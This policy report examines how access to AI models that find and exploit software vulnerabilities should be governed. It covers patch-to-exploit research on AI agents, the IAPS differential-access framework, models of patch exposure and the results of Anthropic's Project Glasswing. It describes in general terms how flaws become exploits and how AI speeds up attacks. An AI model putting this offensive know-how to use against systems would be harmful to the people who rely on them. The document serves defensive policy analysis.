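# Who should hold powerful hacking AI: governing access for governments, infrastructure operators and the public

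## What the capability is and why access to it is disputed

Some mistakes in computer programs let an outsider make a system do what its owner did not allow. Security specialists call these mistakes vulnerabilities. For decades, finding one in well-tested software took rare skill and patience. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, now find vulnerabilities in large numbers and can sometimes write code to exploit them. Who may use such models became a practical question in April 2026, when the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to chosen partners. Access is disputed because the same model could help a hospital find vulnerabilities in its own network or help a criminal find them and hold the hospital to ransom.

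### From a mistake in the code to an attack or a repair

A common programming mistake is to reserve memory for, say, a hundred characters and then copy in whatever a sender supplies without checking its length. A longer message overwrites the neighbouring memory, which usually crashes the program. But if that memory holds the address of the next instruction, a carefully built message can replace the address and give the sender control of the program.

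An attacker who wants to profit from this flaw must take three steps. The first is discovery, which here means noticing that the length check is missing. The second is developing an exploit, the code or procedure that uses the vulnerability to gain access or cause damage. The third is intrusion, in which the attacker runs the exploit against a machine that has the flawed program, then reads files, collects passwords or encrypts data for ransom. Any of these steps can fail. Many flaws cause only a crash, and an exploit is useless against a machine the attacker cannot reach. Attackers also still commonly get in through stolen passwords and deception. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that 31% of breaches began with an exploited vulnerability, making this the most common entry point for the first time in the survey's 19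 years. The data are from 2025, before the newest models.

Defenders start from the same discovery, but more people have to act on it. The finder reports the flaw to the software's maker, generally in private. The maker confirms it, writes a patch (a software change that removes the vulnerability) and releases it, and the flaw gets a number in the CVE list, a public catalogue. The patch protects only the machines that have it, so every organisation that runs the software must then install it, often after trying it on a test system. A zero-day is a flaw that the maker does not yet know about and so has not patched.

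### Why one search serves both sides

The ability to find and exploit software vulnerabilities is called a dual-use cyber capability because it helps with both repairing systems and attacking them. A maintainer who receives a report wants proof that the flaw is real, ideally an input that crashes the program, and an attacker wants the same input to develop an exploit. Even a finished exploit has legitimate uses, because a company with thousands of open reports needs to know which flaws can actually be exploited. A request to search a file for memory errors and demonstrate them looks the same whoever sends it, so a rule about access has to depend heavily on who is asking and what that person does with the answer.

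Releasing a patch also helps attackers, because they can compare the old program with the new one and look for the flaw where the code changed. Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *CyberBinGym*, measured how far AI agents (models that use software tools over many steps) get with this method. For each of 100 real vulnerabilities from 53 widely used open-source projects, they gave the agents two compiled programs, one from before the fix and one from after, with no source code or description of the flaw. An agent was counted as recovering the vulnerability if it produced an input that triggered the fault in the old version but not in the new one. It completed an exploit if it broke into a running copy of the old program and read a secret file.

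OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.6, recovered 88 of the 100 flaws and exploited 20. Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 recovered 85 and exploited six, and Kimi Code with Kimi K3 recovered 64 and exploited none. To test the patch's contribution, Wijayadi and colleagues ran Codex on 20 of the tasks with and without the newer version. Its exploit rate was 25% with the newer version and 10% without it. That difference is only three tasks, so it suggests that patches help but doesn't establish by how much. When the researchers switched on standard compiler protections, Codex repeated only two of its 20 successful exploits. These agents usually found the flaw but could not reliably turn it into a break-in. Stronger models have appeared since, and in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, some of them took over simulated company networks that GPT-5.6 had failed to take over.

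Attackers have taken up the method. In November 2026 Google described an AI framework that analyses security patches and generates exploits from them (Laurente-Ticong, 2026, *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits*). Arghire (2026) reports in *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* that it was used in real intrusions.

All this matters because many organisations are slow to install patches. Almost two months after the disclosure of Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in encryption software, 3% of the encrypted sites among the web's million most popular were still vulnerable. More recently, organisations took an average of 43 days to resolve a critical vulnerability fully, up from 32 the year before, according to Verizon figures cited in the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation*. The US cybersecurity agency CISA now allows federal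 bodies three days for the worst cases, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). Operators have reasons for being slow, since a bad patch can stop a service just as an attack can. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) lists outages within a single week at Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, JPMorgan Chase, the National Security Agency and Apple, which press reports tentatively trace to hurried patching.

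Some attackers exploit flaws before a patch exists. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports an estimate by Google's analysts that in 2025 exploitation began, on average, seven days before a fix was available, compared with 63 days after in 2018. That average combines attacks that began before a patch with attacks that began after one. In one case from the same investigations, at least two groups attacked Microsoft's SharePoint software while the flaw was still a zero-day, and three more did so after the patches were released. Faster patching would have helped only against the three later groups.

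Open-source software has a further difficulty because its repairs happen in public. *PoCEvolve* (2026) points out that a fix often sits in the open code for some time before any detailed report appears. During that time, attackers can read the fix while most users do not know they are exposed. An attacker may not even need the fix. In *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, Schneier (2026) quotes a developer whose own AI agents found an exploit from a rough idea of what the bug concerned, before the public patch existed. Private reporting depends on outsiders learning nothing useful before the patch is released, so it becomes less reliable if a rumour is enough to find an exploit.

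### What AI changes

The clearest change is that attacks take less skill and labour. Working back from a compiled patch to an exploit used to take a specialist days or weeks, while the *CyberBinGym* agents worked within a nominal budget of 1,000 model calls per task. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a report from the Washington research institute CSIS, predicts that AI will give weak attackers technical help they could not have hired and let strong ones run many agents against many targets at once. In May 2026 the Google Threat Intelligence Group identified, for the first time, a zero-day exploit that it believes a criminal group had developed with AI, for use in a mass attack.

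The number of known flaws has also jumped. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities*, a dataset built on the CVE list, includes 17,223 published in November 2026, up from 3,009 in November 2025. November 2025 was unusually low, so October is a fairer comparison, with about four times as many in 2026 as in 2025. The newer flaws are no less severe, and 46% of those published in November 2026 were rated high or critical, compared with 41% a year earlier. However, flaws are published some time after they are discovered, and organisations differ in how readily they assign CVE numbers, so the increase reflects reporting habits as well as AI.

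Attacks have grown more slowly than discoveries. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* examined 1,061 vulnerabilities that people had found with AI help and confirmed real-world exploitation of only 14, or 1.3%, roughly the rate for all vulnerabilities in those six months. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that Google found the number of exploitations had almost doubled. These findings can both be true, because attacks still increase when the share of vulnerabilities exploited stays the same but the total grows. Confirmed cases also include only the attacks that somebody noticed.

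There is no general answer to whether attackers or defenders gain more from this capability. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, examined how AI would alter nine arguments that cyber conflict favours the attacker and nine that it favours the defender, and concluded that the field is too varied for a single verdict. Attackers need to succeed only once and can choose when to strike, while defenders control the network's layout and can monitor what happens on it. Much also depends on timing. Google's deSouza (2026), in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, expects software to become harder to exploit than ever once developers use AI to check code as they write it, and sees the danger in the years before that, while older code is still in use. This is the case for differential access, which means shaping who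 gets the capability, when and in what form, so that defenders gain more from it than attackers.

*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) argues that known flaws and late patching account for much of the exploitation that companies suffer, and that AI may help defenders most by shortening the time to repair. But AI turns up more flaws than people can verify, coordinate and patch, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000*. A defender who receives a powerful model but no additional staff may end up with a longer list of unrepaired flaws.

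### Who wants access

Governments want the capability for more purposes than anyone else. They use it to check their own networks, warn others and break into rivals' systems. Lohn notes that states are the only actors that can claim a legitimate use for offensive hacking. They are also valuable targets because they hold tax records and personnel files and run weapons laboratories. Besides the harm their attacks can do, governments that keep a software flaw secret for espionage leave everyone who runs the software exposed, including their own citizens. There is demand for such flaws. Security Affairs' *Google GTIG* reports that spyware firms sell to government clients and that China-linked espionage groups are the most prolific state users of zero-days. Governments are also an interested party in the dispute because they write the rules for everyone else's access.

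Operators of critical infrastructure, such as power, water, hospitals, banks and telecommunications, want to find and fix security flaws in their own systems, but their resources vary enormously. Hendrix and Faler report that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Mythos had found. A municipal waterworks may run ageing control equipment with hardly any security staff, and CSIS wants such operators to receive outside money and expertise. When an operator fails, it harms patients and households who had no say in its security. An operator with access to the model can also cause harm by installing a fix that halts the service or by letting an intruder take over its account.

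The public is the most varied group seeking access. It includes independent researchers, who look for flaws in other people's products, and open-source maintainers, often volunteers, whose code runs inside banks and ministries. Other people's access already adds to maintainers' work. Since October 2026 the project behind curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, has accepted reports of low and medium severity only in public, where more people can help. Its lead developer cited a flood of submissions, a large part of it from AI-assisted researchers, according to KIberblick. A good model could at least help maintainers sort and fix such reports as fast as they arrive. Researchers need access because outsiders cannot measure what a model does in an attack if its safeguards block the test. The *CyberBinGym* team, from universities in Singapore and California, ran its main experiments under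 trusted-access programmes with the safeguards off. A capable hobbyist without an institution may find it harder to join such programmes.

Extortion gangs, political hackers and bored teenagers can apply for the same kind of account as any other member of the public. If a company opens a model to all software maintainers without checking who they are, these people can get access too. If it checks strictly, it shuts out many of the volunteers who maintain the code.

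### Where someone can control access

How much control anyone has over the model depends first on how the developer distributes it. A closed model runs on computers that its developer or a business partner controls, so the company can refuse a user's request, record it or close the account. Anyone can download, run and alter the parameters of an open-weight model, which are the numbers produced by training that determine its behaviour. CSIS points out that determined users can get round the restrictions on closed models, and that open-weight models have either no restrictions or ones that users can easily remove.

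A model passes these control points, roughly in this order:

1. **Testing before release.** The developer or a government body measures what the model can do in an attack before outsiders can use it.
2. **Selection of users.** The developer decides who gets the model, from a handful of vetted organisations (trusted partners) to anyone with an account.
3. **Safeguards on use.** Refusal training, classifiers that screen requests and answers, and account monitoring limit or report dangerous work.
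4. **Protection of the weights.** The developer guards the files that hold the model's parameters, because a thief who copies them can run the model without supervision.
5. **Export law.** A government forbids or licenses the transfer of a model, or of hacking tools, to people and places abroad.
6. **Criminal law.** Prosecutors can pursue an intruder after the fact, whatever tool the intruder used.

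Much of this list no longer applies to an open-weight model once it is released. The developer can no longer choose who uses the model, monitor what they do with it or keep the weights secret, and cannot take the model back if a later test shows that it is more dangerous than expected.

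## The 2025 proposal to give defenders better access

*Asymmetry by Design*, a May 2025 report by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, proposed a way for developers to decide before release who gets a dangerous model and on what terms. It coined the term "differential access" for this approach, eleven months before Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to its chosen partners. The report criticized developers for asking how criminals might misuse a cyber capability but rarely asking which defenders could use it safely. If a developer refuses everyone, hospitals and software makers cannot use the model, while a foreign intelligence service can steal it, build its own or use a slightly less capable open-weight model. Defenders then face attackers with better tools, which the report calls an "offensive overhang".

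### Three degrees of restriction

IAPS describes three approaches, which become stricter as the model's cyber capabilities grow.

| Approach | Which capabilities | Who gets them | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote Access | Lower-risk ones, such as those already common in open models | Anyone, with extra help for important defenders | Little oversight of misuse |
| Manage Access | Medium-risk ones | Vetted users, in tiers | Slow and complicated to run |
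| Deny by Default | The highest-risk ones, such as skills that would let a small gang attack like a state | A few defenders under close monitoring | Most defenders miss out |

A developer can apply different approaches to different users of the same model. Under Promote Access, developers would not only leave a model open but also offer discounts, technical help and extra computing capacity to the defenders who matter most, because a water company without AI staff gains little from a public download.

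Defenders are supposed to have priority even under Deny by Default. A developer or government that will not share its model can run it on their behalf, either to search their software and report what it finds or to simulate an attack by a well-equipped state and show where their defences fail. This priority is only an aim, because IAPS concedes that in the extreme case only the developer and governments would have access. It is also unclear who would pay. IAPS expects that a company running such a service alone might have to charge more than the neediest organisations can afford.

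### One capability, followed through the process

IAPS gives AI developers six steps to work through for a capability such as writing proof-of-concept exploits. These exploits are working demonstrations of flaws, and both maintainers and criminals want them.

The developer first measures the model's hacking ability on a scale from the UK AI Security Institute, which runs from 0 (no skill) through 2 (apprentice) and 4 (expert) to 6 (a well-resourced state). If the model scores 4 at writing exploits and 2 at everything else, the developer should use the 4. The developer should also allow for outsiders raising that score, since further training or added software tools can make a model far more capable at little cost. The score is only a stand-in for risk, and the authors admit that researchers still know little about which AI-enabled attacks are the most serious threats.

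The developer then sets a goal specific enough to identify who should have the model. "Reduce flaws in open-source software" is too vague. A developer that wants to keep flaws out of new code should favour the people writing that code, while one that wants to clean up existing libraries should favour security researchers. The goal also has to suit the model's capability. A model that writes exploits would have done little to protect Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company that hackers entered in 2021 through a remote login with no second identity check.

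If the developer chooses existing libraries, for example, it then assesses possible recipients on maturity (how secure an organisation is and how readily it can adopt AI tools) and criticality (how much society or the digital economy depends on it). IAPS would give priority to "keystone defenders" such as Apple, Microsoft and Cisco, which score high on both, and to critical organisations with low maturity, such as many power and water operators. Independent researchers and universities come next, as "force multipliers" who are less critical but can find flaws in everyone's software. All recipients should meet minimum standards, including adequate security, no history of malicious behaviour, a clean regulatory record and experience of resolving incidents. These standards suit companies better than individuals, since a lone researcher may have no regulatory record and may never have had an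 incident to resolve.

The authors recommend Manage Access for an expert-level capability with tens of thousands of possible users. Most people would get a model that refuses to write exploits. Authorised researchers would get one that writes exploits but will not plan an attack on a named target, and only the most trusted organisations would get a version with minimal safeguards.

The two remaining steps cover strategy and technical controls. Under the proposal, developers would agree to give major software makers a 90-day window with new tools, modelled on the delay researchers customarily observe before publishing a flaw. A classifier would separate exploit requests from ordinary ones. Researchers would prove their identity when they sign up, log in again whenever they use the exploit feature, and accept more detailed records of what they do. Some will object because those records may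 contain clients' secrets and descriptions of unfixed flaws.

The right approach to access can change with the next model. If that model writes exploits as well as a state agency, researchers would be among the first to lose access. If open-weight models catch up, restricting access achieves little, and the developer may as well promote it. But IAPS sets no score at which a developer should switch approaches, so two careful developers could follow every step and choose different ones.

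### How much protection a head start buys

Early access protects people only if they install fixes before attackers get a comparable model. The following calculation is this report's illustration, not IAPS's.

Suppose defenders find a set of flaws on day 0 and the software's makers release patches the same day. Machines then receive the patches at a constant rate, after a mean wait of 90 days. Attackers gain the capability L days after the defenders did, so L is the diffusion lag. On that day the share of machines still exposed is

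exp(−L/90).

A lag of 60 days leaves 51% of machines exposed, and a lag of 180 days leaves about 14%. Each additional 62 days of lag halves the share. The table shows how much changing each assumption on its own affects these figures.

| Assumption | Exposed after 60 days | Exposed after 180 days |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders find every flaw on day 0, and everyone eventually patches | 51% | 14% |
| Defenders find the flaws at an even pace during the lag | 73% | 43% |
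| The lag is random, with a mean of 60 or 180 days | 60% | 33% |
| 16% of machines never receive the patch | 59% | 27% |

The result depends most on the assumption that defenders find the flaws at the start of the lag. If they find them evenly over the lag, the average share exposed rises to (90/L) × (1 − exp(−L/90)), because patches for recent discoveries have had little time to spread. Flaws that defenders miss remain open on every machine.

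Nobody knows the lag in advance, either. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, treats both waiting times as random. If defenders deploy protection at rate μ, attackers obtain a substitute at rate λ and the developer releases the model publicly after a time τ, the probability that defenders finish before both events is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − exp(−(μ + λ)τ)).

The table's third row applies this formula to machines, with no public release. Exposure rises because an unexpectedly short lag does more damage than an unexpectedly long one prevents. In one of Commey's own examples, deployment takes two years on average and attackers need three months. A one-year exclusive period has an 11% chance of working, and an unlimited one is hardly more likely to work, because attackers are nearly always ready before deployment is finished.

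A constant rate also wrongly implies that everyone patches eventually. In 2025, organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities, partly fixed 58% and left 16% unfixed, according to Verizon figures reproduced by Blizine (2026). Those percentages are of flaws, not machines, so the 16% in the table is a rough proxy for the share of machines that are never patched. Waiting longer helps less if some machines are never patched. If everyone patches eventually, extending the lag from 180 to 360 days cuts exposure from 14% to 2%. If 16% never patch, the same extension cuts it from 27% to 18%, and no delay can bring it below 16%.

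A 90-day mean may not be too pessimistic. Verizon's 43 days for a full patch is a median, according to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year*, and would imply a mean of 62 days if the patching rate were constant. But only 26% of the listed flaws were fully fixed, so the median presumably leaves out the many that organisations never finished patching. The patching rate may also be falling. The median number of listed flaws that an organisation had to patch rose from 11 to 16 in a year, and Abbasi, who works for a company that supplied data to Verizon, writes in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026) that defenders are working harder than ever and still falling behind.

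### From early access to working defences

By June 2026 the idea had become company practice. Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation, which the 2025 report had suggested for a "rapid response force" of keystone defenders, were partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for Mythos. Ee and Kraprayoon, two of the report's authors, were not satisfied. In *Beyond Glasswing* (2026), they compare managed access to a Covid lockdown, which saves lives only if somebody uses the time to make and distribute vaccines. They expect the time to be limited, since open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about eight months.

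Ee and Kraprayoon want the US government to lead a programme like Operation Warp Speed, which paid for and distributed Covid vaccines. The programme would first choose whom to help, based either on how many others an organisation protects (a cloud company may have thousands of customers) or on how serious its failure would be (a water plant may take days to restore). It would then pay for tools that fit how those organisations work, test them on replicas of real control systems, and send engineers to install them where local staff cannot. Ee and Kraprayoon doubt that the market will do this, because small operators with old and varied equipment are unattractive customers.

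A memo to the US administration goes into more detail. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, in *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, ask for three things:

- **A federal access strategy.** Officials would negotiate agreements with AI developers that cover agencies, contractors and infrastructure operators, for future models as well as current ones.
- **A search of the government's own software.** Company programmes concentrate on commercial and open-source code, and only the government can repair programs that it wrote for itself.
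- **Standards and systems for automated defence.** These would include AI that advises operators on what to do when they cannot install a patch.

The memo also proposes that officials negotiate for cheaper models, because Mythos costs about 25 times as much to run as smaller models and an operator with many machines may be unable to afford it even with permission to use it. IAPS's *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access*, by Christopher Covino and Shaun Ee, recommends a broader set of measures: government testing of models' cyber skills, money for defensive research, technical guidance for developers, incentives for developers to serve important defenders, and grants and training for those who adopt the tools.

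The proposal is right that access to a powerful model does not in itself repair anything. It is less certain that these programmes would lead to repairs, because the proposal cites no trial in which such help made repairs faster.

### Restricted or wide access

Vetting tends to favour large firms because they have the security departments, certificates and compliance records that count under the IAPS criteria. A security vendor with early access could also sell services that its excluded rivals cannot match. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes selective access as a new centre of power, in which AI companies help decide which defenders get the best tools. Jaya Baloo, an executive at Aisle, argues in Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?* that limiting access can widen the gap between well-resourced organisations and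 everyone else.

The reply is that large firms protect many people besides themselves. When Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, more than a billion devices can benefit, including those in small clinics. IAPS also suggests that an independent body could vet applicants, particularly where a developer would otherwise be judging a competitor. An article in War on the Rocks proposes emergency admission for qualified defenders at federal agencies, infrastructure operators and cleared contractors during a major incident. These points answer the complaint about protection fairly well for people who use the big firms' products, but much less well for organisations that run obscure or custom-built software. IAPS says competition is outside its expertise and leaves the subject to others.

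Critics also argue that wide access would find and fix more flaws, since thousands of maintainers know code, languages and local systems that a few large firms will never examine. Commey gives a mathematical version of a related argument, that withholding a model delays only those who cannot get something similar elsewhere. If a group obtains substitutes at rate λ per year, the chance that it still has none after t years is exp(−λt). Immediate release would add that same share of the capability's full value for the group at that date. With Commey's illustrative rates, ordinary defenders need 1.43 years on average to obtain a substitute and sophisticated attackers need 1.05. After one year, release would add 50% of the full value for the defenders and 39% for the attackers, so withholding the model would hurt the defenders more. The conclusion reverses if attackers are much slower than defenders.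 If attackers need five years on average and defenders eight months, release would add 3.7 times as much for the attackers after one year.

Supporters of restriction can answer that this comparison leaves out unskilled attackers. A teenager or small gang with no substitute gains almost the whole capability from an open release, and nobody can recall the model afterwards. More searching also does not guarantee more repairs. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* calculates the cost of an accepted fix as the total work of generating reports, checking them, preparing repairs and reviewing them, divided by the number of reports that prove genuine. AI reduces the work of generating reports, but giving the model to more people does not add reviewers. Still, the paper warns defenders against relying on a handful of AI companies, which could raise prices or withdraw access.

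Commey also compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open weights with removable safeguards came out best in 44% of them, a period of defender-only access followed by release in 31%, permanent control in 18% and open weights with minimal restrictions in 7%. These figures are shares of the combinations, not probabilities, and they shift considerably when the ranges of the assumptions change. The comparison is useful for showing that the disagreement depends on how quickly serious attackers can find another source, how much harm unskilled attackers would do, and how many of the defenders who gain access can use it. A period of defender-only access came out best often enough that the choice is frequently about how long to wait before release.

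The calculation of exposed machines supports the further objection that slow fixes waste the head start. CyberScoop reports that organisations fully fixed 38% of the flaws on CISA's list in 2024 and only 26% in 2025, so they were falling behind before the newest models appeared. IAPS answers that early access is best used upstream. If a software maker finds a flaw before it ships the product, customers have nothing to install. For software already in use, an operator can sometimes block the route to a vulnerable machine or change its settings until a patch is practical. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt add that hospitals and utilities need not patch everything, as long as they know which flaws attackers are likely to use.

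Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, found that software makers with early access to Mythos disclosed many more flaws and took no longer than before to fix them. But Mosk could not observe whether customers installed the patches, and the objection is about delays in installing them.

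## Project Glasswing: one company chooses the defenders

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public. The company judged that the model could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, and gave about 50 organisations access so that they could repair their software before anyone else built a comparable model. The programme, called Project Glasswing, began close to what the IAPS proposal calls Deny by Default. By October it had moved to something like Manage Access, and even individual researchers with paid accounts could apply.

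### Why Anthropic held the model back

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that Mythos Preview found thousands of zero-days within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It found nearly all of them without human steering. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching it. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's account into full control of the machine.

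Maintainers had patched all three by the time of the announcement. For many flaws still open, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document describing the flaw. The hash doesn't reveal the flaw, but once the document is public, anyone can recompute the hash and check that Anthropic had the same document in April.

Some outsiders got similar results. Mozilla tried the model on version 150 of its Firefox browser and fixed the 271 vulnerabilities that turned up. With the older Claude Opus 4.6, it had found less than a tenth as many in version 148. The UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-stage attacks. Both results appear in the programme's first progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 22 May.

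According to the same report, the main reason for the restriction was that no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse that could cause severe harm. Anthropic also expected many other developers to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and thought they might release them without adequate safeguards. If that forecast was right, the restriction could only be temporary, and its value depended on what the chosen organisations repaired in the meantime.

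### Who got in

Anthropic named eleven launch partners. They were the cloud companies Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, the hardware makers Apple, Nvidia, Broadcom and Cisco, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, but did not name them.

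In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) acknowledges that the first group had few members from power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. It also comes closest to stating a selection test. Every partner maintained code where a successful attack could be catastrophic, and Anthropic estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The company declined to name the new members, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a press report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also got access.

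The test favours organisations whose code many others use. A company whose control software runs in thousands of waterworks passes easily, while a single waterworks serving 300,000 people does not, however badly those people would suffer if it failed. This preference makes sense because one repair at the supplier can protect every customer. But Anthropic made the estimates itself and did not publish them, so a rejected applicant could not check how it had counted. The words "most partners" also mean that some organisations got in without reaching 100 million, and Anthropic did not explain why in the announcement.

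Partners could use the model on their own systems and on open-source code. Anthropic expected them to search source code, test compiled programs, secure individual devices and stage authorised break-ins. The organisations that joined in June had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

The company committed up to $100 million in usage credits, after which partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (tokens are the fragments of text a model reads and writes). It also donated $4 million to open-source security, with $2.5 million going through the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation.

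### What the partners and the scans found

Project Glasswing has produced two sets of results, and outsiders can check only one. The first covers the partners' own software. By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and most had found hundreds each. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the web's traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and considered the model's false-alarm rate better than that of human testers. Anthropic published these figures as totals because details of unpatched flaws would help attackers, and it described no outside check of the figures.

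By October, the partners' total had grown to at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities, found between April and July, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). Anthropic's own scans of open-source code had added another 5,500. More than 33,000 of these were rated high or critical. The partner figure comes from a survey that covered only some partners, and Anthropic believes the true impact is at least five times as large. That multiplier is hard to assess because partners who found many vulnerabilities may have been more willing to answer. Public records cannot confirm the multiplier either because, as Epoch AI notes, they omit flaws that have been discovered but not disclosed.

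The second set of results comes from Anthropic's scans of open-source projects, which the company documents in more detail. By late May, Mythos Preview had reported 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Six independent security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, then tried to reproduce 1,752 of those 6,202 and rated their severity again. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real and 1,094 (62.4%) to be both real and at least high in severity.

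So the model usually found real flaws but often overrated their severity. Anthropic applied the 62.4% rate to all 6,202 cases and projected nearly 3,900 serious flaws. The projection is sound if the reviewed cases were typical of the rest, but reviewers may have started with the clearest or most alarming ones.

### One flaw from discovery to fix

The wolfSSL case shows how much work follows a discovery. wolfSSL is an open-source library that encrypts connections for billions of devices. It also checks certificates, the signed files that websites use to prove who they belong to. Mythos Preview found a flaw in the library and built an exploit that let an attacker forge certificates. A fake bank site could then have looked legitimate to customers. The flaw scored 9.1 on the standard 10-point severity scale, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Reveals Claude Mythos AI Helped Discover More Than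 10,000 Vulnerabilities*.

Under Anthropic's usual procedure, a person reproduces such a finding and reconsiders its severity. The reviewer then checks whether a fix already exists and writes a detailed private report to the maintainers. The maintainers have to design a patch that fixes the flaw without breaking anything else. wolfSSL's maintainers released their patch, and the flaw entered the public catalogue as CVE-2026-5194. Anthropic held back its full technical analysis for some weeks more. The convention it follows allows 90 days from discovery to disclosure, or about 45 days from the patch if that comes sooner, so that users have time to update.

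Even then the repair is not complete, because wolfSSL is a component. Each manufacturer has to build the corrected version into its own product, and each owner has to install the update. Anthropic counts the flaw as patched once the maintainers release the fix, and nobody has published how many of those billions of devices have received it.

### Where the work stalled

Anthropic posts running totals for its open-source scans on a public dashboard. Alan Coopersmith, an Oracle engineer, quoted the dashboard's first figures in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026), a message to a security mailing list. The later column uses the version dated 2 November (Anthropic, 2026).

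| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

The backlog grew between those dates. Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and learned of about three patches a day.

In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches: most reports were still within the 90-day window, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and the model was adding to the workload of maintainers who already had too much to do. Some had asked Anthropic to slow down.

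The first explanation no longer applies to the early reports, because by November all 1,596 flaws reported up to 22 May were past 90 days. Even if all 629 known patches were for flaws in that group, which is very unlikely, 61% of the group would still have no known fix. Some of the early reports may not have needed a fix, because maintainers asked to receive 1,129 of them without human assessment, and an unknown number of those were presumably wrong.

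How bad the record looks depends on which numbers are used. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares the 37,966 possible flaws with the 217 that Anthropic's detailed ledger marks as fixed, and calls the result a staggering failure. It adds that the ledger gained 11,813 findings but only 15 fixes between early September and early November. Duplicates rose from two to 1,670 over the same period, which VulnCheck takes as a sign that other people find and fix the flaws while Anthropic's reports wait.

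Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared this criticism with the dashboard and accepted about half of it. The ledger's 217 leaves out hundreds of flaws that maintainers fixed without replying to the report, which is why the dashboard's figure is 629. The larger denominator is also misleading, because it includes everything the model flagged, checked or not, and maintainers cannot fix flaws they have not been told about. The table's 12% is therefore fairer than VulnCheck's figure of under 1%, though it is still low.

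VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, also points out that attackers have exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws it traces to Anthropic, and treats this as evidence that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. The inference is weak because a successful programme would also produce a low count. If defenders find and repair a flaw first, attackers should seldom get to use it.

The criticism of Anthropic's accuracy is stronger. The dashboard puts the share of genuine findings at 94.2%, but Cornelißen notes that this covers only the 6,376 findings that outside firms had reviewed, about 17% of the total. It also counts duplicates and problems that maintainers decline to fix as genuine. Results at curl, the data-transfer tool, were much worse. In May its lead developer spent hours on five "confirmed" findings from Mythos and ended up with one low-severity flaw. According to VulnCheck, curl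 rejected 19 of a later batch of 34 published reports as not being vulnerabilities, rated six as low severity and had yet to assess nine. curl is among the most heavily examined programs in the world, so it may be unusually hard to find anything new there, but it is also the kind of project the programme exists to protect.

Anthropic calls human review the rate-limiting step and says it holds confirmed flaws it has not had the capacity to report. In October it launched OSS Scanner, a free service that regularly scans projects whose maintainers sign up. According to Cornelißen, the scanning had by then produced over 29,000 candidate flaws. Reviewers had checked around 6,000 of them, and nearly 5,000 reports had gone to maintainers unchecked because the projects asked for them in that form. Sending unchecked reports gets information out faster but leaves the checking to maintainers, who were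 already short of time.

Cornelißen runs a much smaller search than Anthropic's, checking every finding before reporting it and including a reproducible proof. Maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 reports. A project of that size, unlike Anthropic's, can choose responsive maintainers, but the contrast still suggests that maintainers are more likely to act on reports that have already been verified.

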